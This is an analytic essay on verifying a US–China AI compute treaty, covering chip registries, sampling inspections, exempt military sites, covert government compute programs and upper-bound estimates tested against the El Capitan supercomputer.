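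The draft treaty would also prohibit groups of more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But groups of 16 or fewer would be legal, and if 100,000 businesses owned 16 H100e each, they would hold 1.6 million H100e uncounted by inspectors. The verifier would have to estimate that number, and any error would change its estimate of missing compute by the same amount.

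### Checking the entries

Inspectors and cameras at chip factories would reduce the uncertainty about how many chips exist. A count at the packaging plants would have resolved the difference of 460,000 Blackwell chips between Epoch AI's estimate and the figure from Nvidia's chief executive. Inspectors would also have to monitor rejected chips, because a plant that packages 10 million chips a year could hide 100,000 working ones by falsely reporting 1% of its output as faulty.

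Factory monitoring does little to account for chips made before the agreement, but these matter less every year because production grows so fast. If the world stock grew from 20 million to 200 million H100e under monitoring, at most a tenth of it would predate the agreement.

Audits of sales records would reduce the uncertainty about who owns the chips. Epoch AI's public data don't identify the owners of 3.36 million H100e outside China. An auditor could follow each shipment from the chipmaker through the company that assembles the server to the final buyer. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, relies on rules of this kind. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The resale rule matters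 because smuggled chips are usually first sold to a buyer who looks legitimate.

A registry of serial numbers reduces uncertainty about where each chip is and keeps two owners from showing inspectors the same chips. With a registry, inspectors would have known which chips to look for at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for.

The registry gives inspectors a list to sample from, so they don't have to check every chip. If 1% of the chips listed at a site are missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, inspectors have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling reduces uncertainty about declared sites, but it doesn't help find chips that were never listed.

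Inspectors can't watch every site, and a chip could be moved the day after they count it. Besides cameras, Scher and Thiergart consider chips that prove their location by replying to servers around the world. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers from it. The operator can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracts it can have another machine answer from the right place while the chip works elsewhere.

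Location checks don't require a treaty. CNAS (2026) suggests that the US Commerce Department could require them for export-controlled chips, as a partial remedy for diversion. This would help American officials monitor chips in China, but it would give China no information about chips in the United States.

### Staff, informers and spies

Undeclared sites are the hardest part of the problem because inspectors have no list to work from. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The other three use security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these technical methods until researchers have made much more progress.

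Many people have to know about a large secret site. If each of them independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50. Both figures are probably too high, because a government would choose loyal people for the work and could punish all of them if one talked. Baker and colleagues likewise call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear.

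Interviews have a similar weakness, since staff may lie convincingly, but interviews can still reduce uncertainty about the records. An inspector can ask a shipping clerk and a technician about the same delivery and compare their answers.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other side's permission. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. If a spy reports an undeclared building, inspectors can visit it in what arms control specialists call a challenge inspection. But agencies may not want to show their evidence to an international body, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties would find such evidence harder to verify. A tip about one building is also more useful for exposing a false declaration than for setting an upper limit, because it gives little information about the total.

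### Whether secret programs buy through traceable channels

Sales audits help with secret government programs only if those programs buy their chips through channels that leave records. Chinese military purchases suggest that many do. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on three years of procurement documents that the Chinese military published, including requests to deploy models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, the data firm Wirescreen reviewed 3,800 procurement records and found more than 500 cases in which military units asked for Nvidia chips by name or specification. Some of those units work on simulating nuclear explosions.

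These documents are better evidence of demand than of quantity, because they record what units asked for, and some of the chips may never have arrived. A unit with a very sensitive project could also keep its order out of the published records, so it would not be counted among the 500.

However, a chipmaker's sales records may not show who ends up with the chips. According to CNAS, researchers discovered in late 2024 that Huawei had likely used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips made by TSMC. An auditor who read only TSMC's sales records would have seen Sophgo listed as an apparently legitimate customer.

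A full chip balance would have had a good chance of catching this. A monitor at the TSMC factory that made the chips would have counted them, and inspectors who later visited Sophgo would have found almost none. The total chip count was correct but attributed these chips to the wrong owner, as with the roughly 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China. But inspectors might have needed a year to notice, and Huawei could have used the chips in the meantime.

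The method is much weaker when the government controls the factory as well as the buyer. China could run an undeclared production line, though it would still need memory and packaging for the chips. The United States could legally order from Nvidia through a contractor with a security clearance. The contractor would be in the registry, and inspectors would ask to see its chips. The government would then have to let them in or claim an exemption.

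### Military sites

Governments have usually kept inspectors away from their most sensitive sites. The United States lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear sites but excludes activities of direct national security significance. Under the agency's standard agreement, even countries without nuclear weapons can ask to withdraw uranium from inspection while they use it to power submarines. An AI agreement with a similar exemption would leave out most of the computing that a rival worries about.

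There is a serious case for exempting classified sites from inspection. Inspectors from a rival state would learn which buildings matter, and in a war those buildings would be targets. They might identify staff or see enough of the equipment to guess at the work. Even the number of chips is sensitive if it reveals how much codebreaking an agency can do. A government that had to open these sites might refuse to sign the treaty, leaving the verifier with no rights even at the commercial data centers that hold most of the world's chips.

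If nothing limits how many chips an exempt site can hold, a government can legally hide any number of them by moving them there and honestly reporting them as exempt. The other side would have to assume the worst and might build a secret reserve of its own. This objection to exemptions seems the stronger argument when there is no cap, but much weaker when inspectors can limit the number of chips inside without learning what they are used for.

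Arms control offers some precedents for inspecting secret equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. In a secret data center, technicians could stop the work, cover the labels and screens, and let inspectors count accelerators. The inspectors would have to open a few servers at random to confirm what was in them. The agency running the data center would lose some computing time, which is a significant drawback if the machines support military operations around the clock.

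If the government won't let inspectors inside a site, they could record each accelerator that enters or leaves and treat the whole site as a single entry in the chip balance. They would need to know how many chips were inside on the first day and watch every entrance. An accelerator module fits in a briefcase, so a determined agency could bring in small numbers unseen, but bringing in 100,000 that way would be impractical.

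A power meter outside the fence provides a separate limit. If a meter showed that the NSA's Utah Data Center never drew more than 20 of its 65 megawatts, the limit for the site would fall from 148,000 H100e to about 45,000. Detailed readings could reveal when the agency was training a model, but inspectors would need only the highest hourly reading in each month to set an upper limit. They would also have to know about any generators inside the fence.

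None of these methods shows what the chips are doing, which appeals to the agency but means that a verifier can't distinguish weather forecasting from a banned training run. Baker and colleagues propose using physically secured chips to re-run samples of the declared work and report only whether the declaration was true. They list several unsolved problems, and an intelligence agency would need great confidence in the secured chips before giving them access to secret code.

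In *AI 2040*, chips would eventually have software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time. A military would be very unlikely to let a rival stop the machines it planned to use in a war, so military sites would need some other arrangement, probably with a fixed allotment of chips.

Access rights can also help when a government refuses to honor them. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define refusal as a violation, just as nuclear inspectors have been able to assume the worst about a state that blocks them. The verifier would still not know how many chips were at the site.

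### The AI Futures Project's model of a covert project

*AI 2040*'s supplement on covert projects estimates how much compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. If both the diversion and the American countermeasures were competent, the supplement estimates with 80% confidence that China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million.

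The project's median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, which does not account for the chance that the other side detects the program. The table puts these figures on a common base of 200 million and includes the number that would be missing if verifiers traced 98.5% of the stock.

| | Share of 200 million | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Missing if verifiers trace 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Top of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
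| Median before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Covert project in the scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Bottom of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |

The covert project can be a sixth the size of the missing remainder of 3 million chips because most of those chips need not belong to it. Some would have broken without a record, and others would be with private smugglers or in countries that joined the agreement late. A government would also have trouble powering and staffing all 3 million in secret. So 500,000 chips is a reasonable assumption for a story and is well within the project's interval. A strict upper limit would still be 3 million, since the verifier couldn't show that any of the missing chips were harmless.

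According to the scenario, a secret program with 500,000 H100e, one four-hundredth of the world's 200 million, would make slow progress. About half of the world's compute is doing AI research, so the program would have about one two-hundredth of what open research uses. It could still do about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, somewhat more than informal estimates of the training compute for the largest models of 2026.

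These estimates are rough. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, says that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and is still very uncertain. He thinks further work could improve the analysis a lot.

### Objections to the model

In a discussion after the AI Futures Project released its scenario, one critic thought the scenario gave too much weight to covert projects. The critic estimated a more than 70% chance that espionage would expose such a project, at least in a world where governments had already destroyed their chip factories, but gave no calculation for the figure. That leaves up to a 30% chance that a project stays hidden.

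The same critic's impression was that most chips break after about five years. If that is right, a covert project with 500,000 H100e would lose around 100,000 a year and have almost nothing left by the mid-2030s, long before the scenario ends. To keep operating, it would have to obtain new chips from a monitored supply chain, risking exposure each time. A careful operator could delay this by keeping spares or running the chips gently.

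One reply in defense of the scenario was that a hidden cluster's importance depends on how much computing power everyone else has. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little while the open world had vastly more, but it might gain a great deal if the world had given up advanced computing and the project kept improving its methods for a decade. Shrinking the legal stock therefore involves a trade-off for a chip balance, because a 1% error would leave fewer chips unresolved but each hidden chip would matter more.

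Another commenter worried that both governments would cheat. Each could gain an advantage from AI more powerful than the agreement allows, and each could probably hide more than any private group. Someone else replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. If both did cheat, a verifier that answered only to them might not investigate thoroughly. The draft treaty's governing council would start with only the United States and China as members, so this risk deserves more attention than it usually gets.

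Critics have also compared chip registration to a global surveillance state. The writer Scott Alexander responds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) by comparing the rules to those for medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, whose factories and pharmacies also have to register and accept inspections. He guesses that the rules would make chips a few percent more expensive. Alexander acknowledges in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that some of his writing went into the scenario.

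His comparison is persuasive about the burden on companies but less so about verification. The government inspects pharmacies to control medicines, but in a chip agreement it would be the main suspect and would also run the registry. Foreign inspectors would therefore need direct access to factories and sites, which is the part governments would find hardest to accept. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* called the plan's methods for preventing cheating "pretty far-out" and its politics a bit like a fairy tale.

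### What a balance would do for the American limit

Suppose a verifier had a working chip balance for the end of 2026, with a world stock of 38 million H100e and a 1% error. That would leave 380,000 H100e unaccounted for. Even if the US government had hidden all of them, they would be about 2.5% of 15 million H100e, the upper limit on its holdings based on sales and ownership records.

The registry would also cover the chips in Amazon's secret regions, which can't be distinguished from Amazon's other chips using ownership records. Because the registry would list every chip's location, it would show these regions as sites of known size, even if inspectors never learned who used them.

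Exempting sites from inspection would raise the limit again. If the United States refused all access to the two NSA sites in Utah and at Fort Meade, the verifier would have to allow for up to 284,000 H100e there, based on their power supply. The total outside the count would then be about 660,000 H100e.

No verifier could have reached 1% accuracy by then, even if an agreement had existed. About half of the 38 million H100e were sold before 2026, many through intermediaries, and nobody registered them at the time. A 5% error would leave 1.9 million H100e unresolved, not counting compute at any exempt sites.

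## The limits combined, and tested on a machine whose size is public

Without a registry of chips, an analyst has to combine separate limits from sales, spending and power. The analyst can test two of the conversions on El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's nuclear weapons supercomputer. It runs in the laboratory's Secure Computing Facility, but its chip count, power draw and price are public.

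### El Capitan's size from its power and its price

Published chip counts differ slightly even for a public machine like the supercomputer El Capitan. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan* lists 46,080 of AMD's MI300A chips, the total for the current 90 cabinets of 512 chips each. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives 44,544, the total for the 87 cabinets the machine had when it debuted in 2024.

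AMD rates the MI300A at 1,961 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The H100's rate is 1,979 trillion, which is half the headline figure on NVIDIA's data sheet because that figure assumes the chip can skip some of the arithmetic. One MI300A is therefore 0.99 H100e, and El Capitan has about 45,700 H100e.

Suppose an analyst knew only El Capitan's power or its price. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists the machine's power as 29.7 megawatts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE/NNSA, Lab Announce Partnership with Cray to Develop NNSA's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2019) put the price at $600 million, and Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) repeated that figure when the laboratory dedicated the machine. The table converts both numbers to H100e, first with values for the H100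 and then with more generous ones.

| Starting point | Conversion | Inferred H100e | Share of the true 45,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | H100, 1.45 kW | 20,400 | 45% |
| Power | GB200, 0.83 kW | 35,800 | 78% |
| Power | Floor for the end of 2026, 0.44 kW | 67,500 | 148% |
| Price | Typical H100 in 2025, $26,000 | 23,100 | 50% |
| Price | Lowest reported H100 price, $20,000 | 30,000 | 66% |
| Price | Floor for the end of 2026, $10,000 | 60,000 | 131% |

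With H100 values, both "limits" are about half the true figure. They are within 15% of each other, so an analyst might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

### Which assumptions failed

El Capitan needs less than half as much electricity per H100e as a cluster of H100s, but the power calculation assumed that they needed the same amount. The chip accounts for part of the difference, a factor of about 1.26. The MI300A has a design power of 550 watts, according to AMD, compared with 700 watts for the H100.

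The hardware around the chip matters more. In an H100 cluster, the ordinary processors, memory and networking use about as much power as the H100s, while the MI300A has ordinary processor cores and shared memory in the same package. TOP500's core count fits a machine of 45,000 chips, so El Capitan drew about 660 watts per chip in the benchmark, 110 more than the chip's design power. This difference in surrounding hardware accounts for another factor of about 1.73, and the two factors together make the H100 figure 2.2 times too high.

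Even someone who knew which chip the machine used could have underestimated how many it had. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives a rule of thumb that a data center's total power is roughly twice the design power of its chips. That works out to 1,100 watts per MI300A, so 29.7 megawatts would run only 27,000 chips.

The benchmark may not have pushed the machine to its highest draw, and the measurement may leave out some supporting equipment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives a peak of 36 megawatts. At the H100's 1.45 kilowatts, that still implies only about 24,800 H100e. (An outsider would more likely have known the building's supply than the machine's draw. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reported that the laboratory had to bring more power to the data center, and a limit based on the full supply would have been higher.)

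The price calculation failed because Livermore paid about $13,100 per H100e for a whole machine, while a single H100 cost $20,000 or more. The laboratory signed the contract in August 2019, before the AI boom pushed up accelerator prices. It also got much more computing than the contract promised. The 2019 announcement described a machine with a peak of more than 1.5 exaflops (1.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second), due in late 2022. The machine that entered service in 2024 peaks at almost 2.9 exaflops, and Nextgov still gave the price as $600 million.

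The machine's power use was easier to predict. The Next Platform, a trade outlet, expected about 30 megawatts before the chips' maker was known. An estimate of a site's computing can therefore be off by a factor of two even when the forecast of its electricity use is good.

The same Livermore page gives El Capitan's 16-bit peak as 18,248 petaflops, about 40% of what AMD's specification implies for 46,080 chips, without explaining the difference. If the lower figure were right, El Capitan would match only about 18,400 H100s in 16-bit work, and the power limit of 20,400 would have held. Epoch defines an H100e by the chip's 8-bit specification, so the count of 45,700 stands, but the machine may be less useful for training than that many H100s.

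### What the test changes

The budget limit for the United States assumed that agencies paid at least $20,000 per H100e in fiscal 2023 and 2024. El Capitan cost $13,100 per H100e, so the assumed minimum was too high. At that price, the $20 billion counted for those two years would buy 1.5 million H100e instead of 1 million, which raises the overall limit from 9.5 million to 10 million.

The $10,000 assumed for 2025 and 2026 is still below what Livermore paid, so it doesn't need to change. It leaves less margin than it appears to, though, because newer chips should be cheaper per H100e. If agencies had paid less than $10,000 by the same proportion as Livermore paid less than $20,000, their purchases in those two years would rise by another 2 million H100e. Such a discount seems unlikely for millions of chips during a shortage, but one or two large old contracts might have secured it.

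The limit for the two NSA sites assumed 0.44 kilowatts per H100e. El Capitan uses 0.79 at peak power, and a further efficiency improvement as large as the one from the H100 to the GB200 would reduce that to 0.45. The same improvement applied to El Capitan's measured draw gives 0.38. An upper limit should use 0.38, the lowest of these figures, which raises the total for the two sites from 284,000 to about 330,000 H100e.

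The limit from sales records passes the test easily, but only because it is so loose. El Capitan makes up about 1.4% of the 3.36 million H100e in the unattributed remainder, so a secret machine of the same size would not have stood out.

### The American limits side by side

The table shows the limits for the end of 2026, with both corrections.

| Limit | H100e | Holdings covered | Weakest assumption | Direction of error |
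|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and ownership | 15 million | Machines the government owns | No large unrecorded line of chips | Probably far too high, since most unnamed owners are ordinary businesses |
| Budget, purchases | 5.5 million | Machines the government owns | Agencies spend at most $20 billion a year | Too low if they spend more, too high if they spend less |
| Budget, rentals | 4.5 million | Chips rented in classified cloud regions | The same $20 billion, and a landlord who charges only costs | Too low if companies installed much more than agencies had paid for |
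| Site power | 330,000 | All accelerators at the NSA's Utah site and Computing Center-2 at Fort Meade | The supply has not grown since construction | Too low after an expansion, otherwise probably too high |

The first two rows cover the same machines, so the smaller number applies, and the government can own at most 5.5 million H100e. Sales records would set the lower limit only if agencies could spend more than about $55 billion a year on accelerators, which is half of the combined intelligence budgets.

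Rented chips are separate from owned ones, and ownership records give no useful limit on them. The 4.5 million therefore has to be added, for a total of 10 million.

The smallest number in the table, 330,000 H100e, limits only what the two NSA sites can hold. It doesn't prevent the government from putting millions elsewhere, and it doesn't reduce the 10 million, because agencies could spend the same money on chips for other buildings. It is useful for questions about those two sites, such as whether the Utah Data Center could run a training cluster of 500,000 H100e.

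El Capitan provides a known minimum of about 45,700 H100e. The upper limit is more than 200 times as high.

### How errors combine

Suppose an estimate is the product of three numbers. The analyst is 90% confident that each of the first two is within a factor of 2 of the truth, and 90% confident that the third is within a factor of 1.5. If all three are off by these full factors in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6.

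Independent errors will usually cancel in part. The standard way to combine them is to take the logarithm of each factor, square the logarithms, add them up, take the square root and convert back:

exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 2.9

If the best estimate is 100,000 H100e, the 90% range runs from about 35,000 to 290,000, and the worst case is 600,000. The range is suited to reporting a best estimate, and the worst case to setting an upper limit.

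The figure of 2.9 is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose the two factors of 2 both depend on a guess about the chip mix. If the site has newer chips than the analyst thinks, both numbers are wrong in the same direction, so the two factors combine into a single factor of 4 and the joint factor becomes 4.2. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the truth is more than six times the estimate rises from about 0.3% to 2%.

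El Capitan's power estimate had this problem on a small scale. It was off by a factor of 1.26 for the chip and 1.73 for the hardware around it. Both errors came from the same wrong guess that the machine was like an H100 cluster, so they multiplied to 2.2, compared with about 1.8 under the rule for independent errors.

Shared assumptions also make separate estimates agree more closely than they should. The power and price estimates for El Capitan used different evidence, but both were wrong because they relied on the same H100 comparison. The estimates of chip smuggling into China may have a similar weakness. Epoch AI finds its median of 660,000 H100e fairly close to the median of 452,000 from an analyst at ChinaTalk. But ChinaTalk's estimate started from the earlier CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's resale model also builds on CNAS's numbers. If CNAS misjudged the size of the black market,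 the later estimates would partly repeat the mistake.

Epoch corrects for one such problem in its own model, which splits 2025 into the periods before, during and after the ban on Nvidia's H20 chip. Drawing each period's sales independently would have made the range for the year too narrow, because a high draw in one period would often offset a low draw in another. Epoch therefore multiplies the sales in all three periods by the same random factor, which can raise or lower the year's total by a factor of about 2.3 within its 90% range.

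Most of the uncertainty in the American budget limit comes from not knowing what the agencies spend. The modest calculation, with $2 billion a year and ordinary costs, gave about 450,000 H100e, and the generous one now gives 10 million. The spending assumption accounts for a factor of 10 in that 22-fold difference, and prices for about 2.2. Treating the two as independent would reduce the joint factor to about 11 and the top of the range to 5 million, but that isn't a safe limit because the $2 billion was an illustration, not a measured median. Better price data can't narrow the range much, so someone would have to find out what the agencies spend.

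### Why China's limit is different

China's limit comes from chip supply. At the end of 2025, the whole country had at most about 3.6 million H100e, including smuggled chips. For a rough limit at the end of 2026, the analyst can add three amounts:

- 1.2 million from Huawei, if it makes twice the top of Epoch's range for 2025;
- 1.3 million from smuggling, the top of Epoch's range for 2025 repeated;
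- 400,000 from legal Nvidia purchases, as many as in all earlier years together.

That gives about 6.5 million H100e. This total covers every accelerator in the country, including those held by ordinary companies such as ByteDance, so the amount available for secret work is probably much smaller.

A limit based on spending would be lower. The American assumption of $20 billion is about 2% of the US defense budget. The same share of the Pentagon's highest estimate of Chinese defense spending would be $9 billion a year, which would buy and rent about 4.5 million H100e at the American prices. Smuggled chips would cost more, since Epoch says they may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But the 6.5 million limit is better because it doesn't depend on any guess about Chinese spending.

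The main difference between the two countries is that China's chip supply would still limit its secret computing if it spent far more than outsiders think. If the United States did the same, the limit of 10 million would be wrong, and no other limit applies to rented chips.

The two limits also count some of the same chips, because smuggled chips come out of the same unattributed remainder as the American limit of 15 million. The two countries can't both reach their limits with the same chips.

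A Chinese site's power draw would be a poor guide to its AI compute if its hardware were unknown. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, took first place from El Capitan in June 2026, in its first appearance on the TOP500 list (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). It draws 42.2 megawatts, enough for 96,000 H100e at 0.44 kilowatts each, but it has no accelerators and uses about 45,000 custom-designed CPUs instead.

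LineShine can still do some AI work that a count of accelerators misses. On a benchmark closer to AI computing, it reached 7.9 exaflops, equal to the 16-bit peak of about 8,000 H100s. Experts told Reuters that ranking first did not make it the world's fastest computer for AI, according to The Express Tribune (2026). One such machine would hardly change a limit of 6.5 million. It is harder to say how many others exist. TOP500 (2026) notes that nobody reported another big Chinese system for the November list, but owners choose whether to submit their machines.

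### If the state planned years ahead

The limits so far assume that a government buys roughly as other customers do. A government that began preparing several years earlier could exceed some of these limits.

| Limit | As calculated | With years of planning |
|---|---|---|
| United States, purchases | 5.5 million | 8 million |
| United States, rentals | 4.5 million | No firm limit if companies build first and charge later |
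| Two NSA sites | 330,000 | 660,000 if the supply has doubled |
| China, all accelerators | 6.5 million | 9.2 million |

El Capitan's contract shows how an American agency could get more for its money by signing a fixed-price contract years in advance, before choosing the chip, and taking delivery when better chips were available. If agencies had arranged to spend all $80 billion from fiscal 2023 through 2026 on hardware at the 2026 price of $10,000 per H100e, they would get 8 million H100e. This would be hard to keep secret, because deliveries worth $80 billion in a single year would equal about 40% of what the world spent on AI chips in 2025, and other buyers would notice the shortage.

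By renting, an agency could get more compute than its budget suggests. If it promised a cloud company years of future payments, little of the cost would appear in the budget by the end of 2026. At $10,000 per H100e, every $10 billion the company spent on hardware would add a million H100e. The company's shareholders would see the spending, but it could look like ordinary expansion.

Planning would also weaken the limit from sales records, because a hyperscaler could buy chips in its own name for a government building and Epoch would count them as the hyperscaler's. If sales stay level in 2026, the five largest companies will own about 27 million H100e. Each 1% of those that they secretly passed to the government would be another 270,000 H100e that the limit of 15 million doesn't include.

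A limit based on site power could be too low if an agency has a supply that outsiders have never measured. An agency that planned for AI when it designed a site could have reserved space for more transformers, or built a second site among commercial data centers, and the calculation would miss that extra power.

China could plan ahead and use a few disciplined front companies instead of the open black market, whose dealers talk to reporters. The public allegations total about 282,000 H100e. If all of them were true and only 5% of diverted compute had come to light, which is half the lowest rate Epoch considers plausible, smugglers would have taken 5.6 million H100e by the end of 2025.

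Sales records rule that out, because even the generous estimate of chips outside China without a named owner was only 5 million H100e at that date. Replacing the 2.3 million smuggled H100e in the Chinese limit with 5 million raises the total to 9.2 million. For China to have that many, nearly every chip without a named owner, including those in El Capitan, would have to have gone there.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for chips that already existed when the treaty began. A government that expected such a treaty would therefore try to build its hidden stock before signing, while it could still buy chips without accounting for them.
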